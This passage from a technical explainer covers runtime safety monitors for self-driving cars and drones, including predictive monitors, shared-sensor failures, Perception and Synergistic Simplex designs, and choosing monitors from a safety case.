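The current-state monitor detected many faults but did not increase the number of completed missions, because it often intervened too late to save the mission. The third monitor was not designed to check mission rules, so its detection rate of zero can't be used to judge the value of prediction. The gain from 44% to 73% is well outside the margin of error of about 9 percentage points. But only the fourth monitor predicted both mission progress and driving safety, so the test does not show how much each prediction contributed.

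The monitor also had to predict far enough ahead. When it predicted one step ahead, it detected 97% of future mission faults, but the car completed only 52% of its missions. At four steps, the monitor detected 86% of faults and the car completed 72% of its missions. Predicting eight steps ahead gave almost the same completion rate, 73%. A high detection rate is therefore a poor measure of a monitor if many of its detections come too late.

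Longer predictions can also cause more false alarms, because small errors grow with each step. In runs without faults, the monitor rejected 1% of acceptable commands when it predicted one step ahead, 8% at four steps and 11% at six. The rate fell to 2% at eight steps, but this may be chance, because the test seems to have included only about six runs for each setting. All its mission success rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests this number.

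The fallback started in all 30 failed runs with the predictive monitor but did not save the mission. It slows the car and keeps it in its lane, which cannot bring it back to a missed checkpoint. In 24 of these runs, the car also violated driving-safety limits. Nine runs involved late or missing detection, but detection was not the main reason for the remaining failures. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the system needs a better way to recover, such as planning a new route.

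The predictive monitor took about 0.08 milliseconds per step, so it again added little computing time. Building an accurate model of how the car and the mission will develop is harder. Other drivers are less predictable on a real road than in this simulator, so the monitor might reject more good commands or accept more bad ones there.

### When the monitor fails with the system

The check on the drone's 80 m limit missed the frozen altimeter because the monitor used the same reading as the autopilot. More computing power or a better formula would not have helped. Shared software can also hide a fault if one error corrupts both a command and the calculation meant to check it.

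Even a small overlap between the causes of failure in the main system and in its monitor can outweigh the monitor's quality. In the earlier calculation for aircraft, a main system that failed once in 10,000 hours and safeguards that missed one failure in 100,000 gave a combined rate of one per billion hours. Suppose that 1% of the main system's failures come from a position sensor it shares with the monitor, and that the monitor misses all of them. The combined rate is then at least 0.0001 × 0.01, or one per million hours, which is a thousand times worse however well the monitor handles other faults.

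Complete independence has drawbacks too. A second sensor adds weight, and a simple monitor with little information may stop the machine unnecessarily. Unnecessary stops are a problem for Perception Simplex, a design for self-driving cars in which a simple, verified program checks a neural network's obstacle detection. The program looks for obstacles in laser data and brings the car to a full stop if the network has missed one that matters.

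The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the laser scanner and the program's settings. With k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 m, for example, an obstacle 0.5 m high is certain to be detected only within 15 m. The car must therefore drive slowly enough to stop in that distance. The program also does not know where the lanes are, so it may stop for a parked car in the next lane.

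### When a monitor may use a neural network's output

In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the verified program uses the neural network's lane boundaries to decide how to respond to obstacles. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores obstacles further away. Safety standards normally prohibit a monitor from relying on such unverified information. The paper sets out when it is acceptable, based on how the information relates to the function the monitor is checking, in this case obstacle detection.

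| Relation to the obstacle detector | Possible example | May the monitor use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither output depends on the other | Lane boundaries | Yes |
| The detector depends on it | Image processing before detection | No, because one fault could affect both the detector and the monitor |
| It depends on the detector | A planned path | No, because the proof does not cover the resulting loop |

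Under these conditions, the monitor still protects the car if the obstacle detector is the only part that fails. The proof does not cover a simultaneous lane error. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error leads directly to unsafe driving, f₂ the chance that an obstacle error does so without a working monitor, and f₃ the chance that a lane error corrupts the monitor. If both the lane and obstacle outputs are wrong, the chance of unsafe driving is:

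- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a monitor
- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

If f₁ is 10%, f₂ is 90% and f₃ is 50%, these come to 91%, 10% and about 51%. The paper describes the added risk as marginal, but it could be large if lane errors often mislead the monitor. The overall effect depends on how often both outputs are wrong at once.

Bansal and colleagues call two functions independent if neither feeds into the other, but such functions can still share a cause of failure, so they may be wrong together more often than the word "independent" suggests. In the paper's tests, one neural network produced both outputs from the same camera and laser data, so glare or a dirty lens could affect both. The paper assumes that the sensors work and, in the tests, that lane detection is correct. It also assumes that obstacles are stationary. The guarantee still covers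 obstacles moving away from the car, but not a pedestrian stepping into the road.

In simulations, lane data reduced the monitor's unnecessary stops. In one test, the network missed an obstacle in the car's own lane. The car hit it in all ten runs without a monitor, but in none with Perception Simplex or the design that uses lane data. In another test, the missed obstacle was next to the lane and posed no danger. The car completed only one of ten runs with Perception Simplex because it stopped unnecessarily, but it completed seven with lane data. With lane data, it took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 without a monitor.

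The tests did not include wrong lane boundaries. If an obstacle were in the car's own lane but the network placed it in the next one, the monitor would release the accelerator when it should brake. Such errors can occur on real roads, as when the Cruise taxi misjudged its lane position, although that error came from a map.

The monitor can also send the planner the missed obstacle's location and request a new route before ordering a stop. In a separate simulation, this let the car finish 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. The monitor still checks the new route, so it does not rely on the planner being correct.

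### Choosing monitors from the safety case

With so many possible checks, engineers need a way to decide which ones a system requires. They often choose them by judgement or according to the data that happen to be available. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, start instead from the safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to operate. Their method has four main steps:

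1. Take each claim, assumption and piece of evidence in the safety case.
2. Write a challenge, a statement that would undermine it if it became true during operation.
3. Identify the evidence that would support the challenge.
4. Define what to monitor, the criterion for judging it and the trigger that requires action.

Their main example is a self-driving car. One claim is that its object detector meets a safety requirement, and the challenge is that its performance on the road does not. The supporting evidence would be measurements of that performance, which leads to this row of their table:

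| Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian detections across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | More than 10% above the rate in testing |

Suppose testing found two misses per 1,000 miles and the trigger is 10% higher, at 2.2. If the company evaluated each 1,000 miles separately, three misses would exceed the trigger. But if misses occur independently at an average of two, about a third of 1,000-mile stretches will contain three or more by chance. Over 200,000 miles, the company would expect 400 misses and the trigger would be 440. The count would exceed that by chance only about 2% of the time. A fleet of 100 cars each driving 100 miles a day would need 20 days to cover the distance, so this monitor is too slow to prevent a particular collision. Its purpose is to show whether the detector is performing worse than the safety case claims.

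The company also needs a way to count the misses, since a car cannot report a pedestrian that none of its software detected. The company could compare the detector's output with a second sensor's, or have people review a sample of the recordings. If the second sensor tends to miss the same pedestrians, the two sets of errors are not independent and the measured miss rate will be too low.

The car may still be safe when the trigger is reached. In this example, the detector performed much better in testing than the requirement demanded, so a 10% increase is still within the permitted rate. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy propose that the responsible organisation investigate which parts of the safety case are affected. It might find that another detector compensates for the misses, and record that as a rebuttal. Otherwise it might lower the cars' speed, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme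 case, take the fleet out of service.

Many of the other monitors in their table are records rather than programs that run on the car. They include reports of changes to the vehicle, software bug reports and the date of the last camera calibration. Such records can reveal problems that an onboard check would miss. For HAKUTO-R, a notice of the new landing site could have prompted a review of the filter's limit.

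The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, a short guide to robots and autonomous systems, also recommends checking the safety case for assumptions to monitor, such as the minimum light level a camera may need. The delivery drone's safety case might assume that the wind is never too strong for its motors to counter. A wind-speed monitor could then warn the operator before the drone starts to drift, whereas the area monitor reports the problem only when the drone nears the boundary.

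The method links each monitor to a reason, so engineers can explain why they need it and what to review when it triggers. The paper illustrates the method but does not measure whether it finds more problems than engineering judgement does. The method can also miss a challenge that nobody thinks of. Inferred limits could help because they do not depend on an engineer's list. An engineer could compare them with the safety case's assumptions before deployment. The developer of the water-sampling drone found the pump fault in a similar way, by asking why an expected limit was missing.
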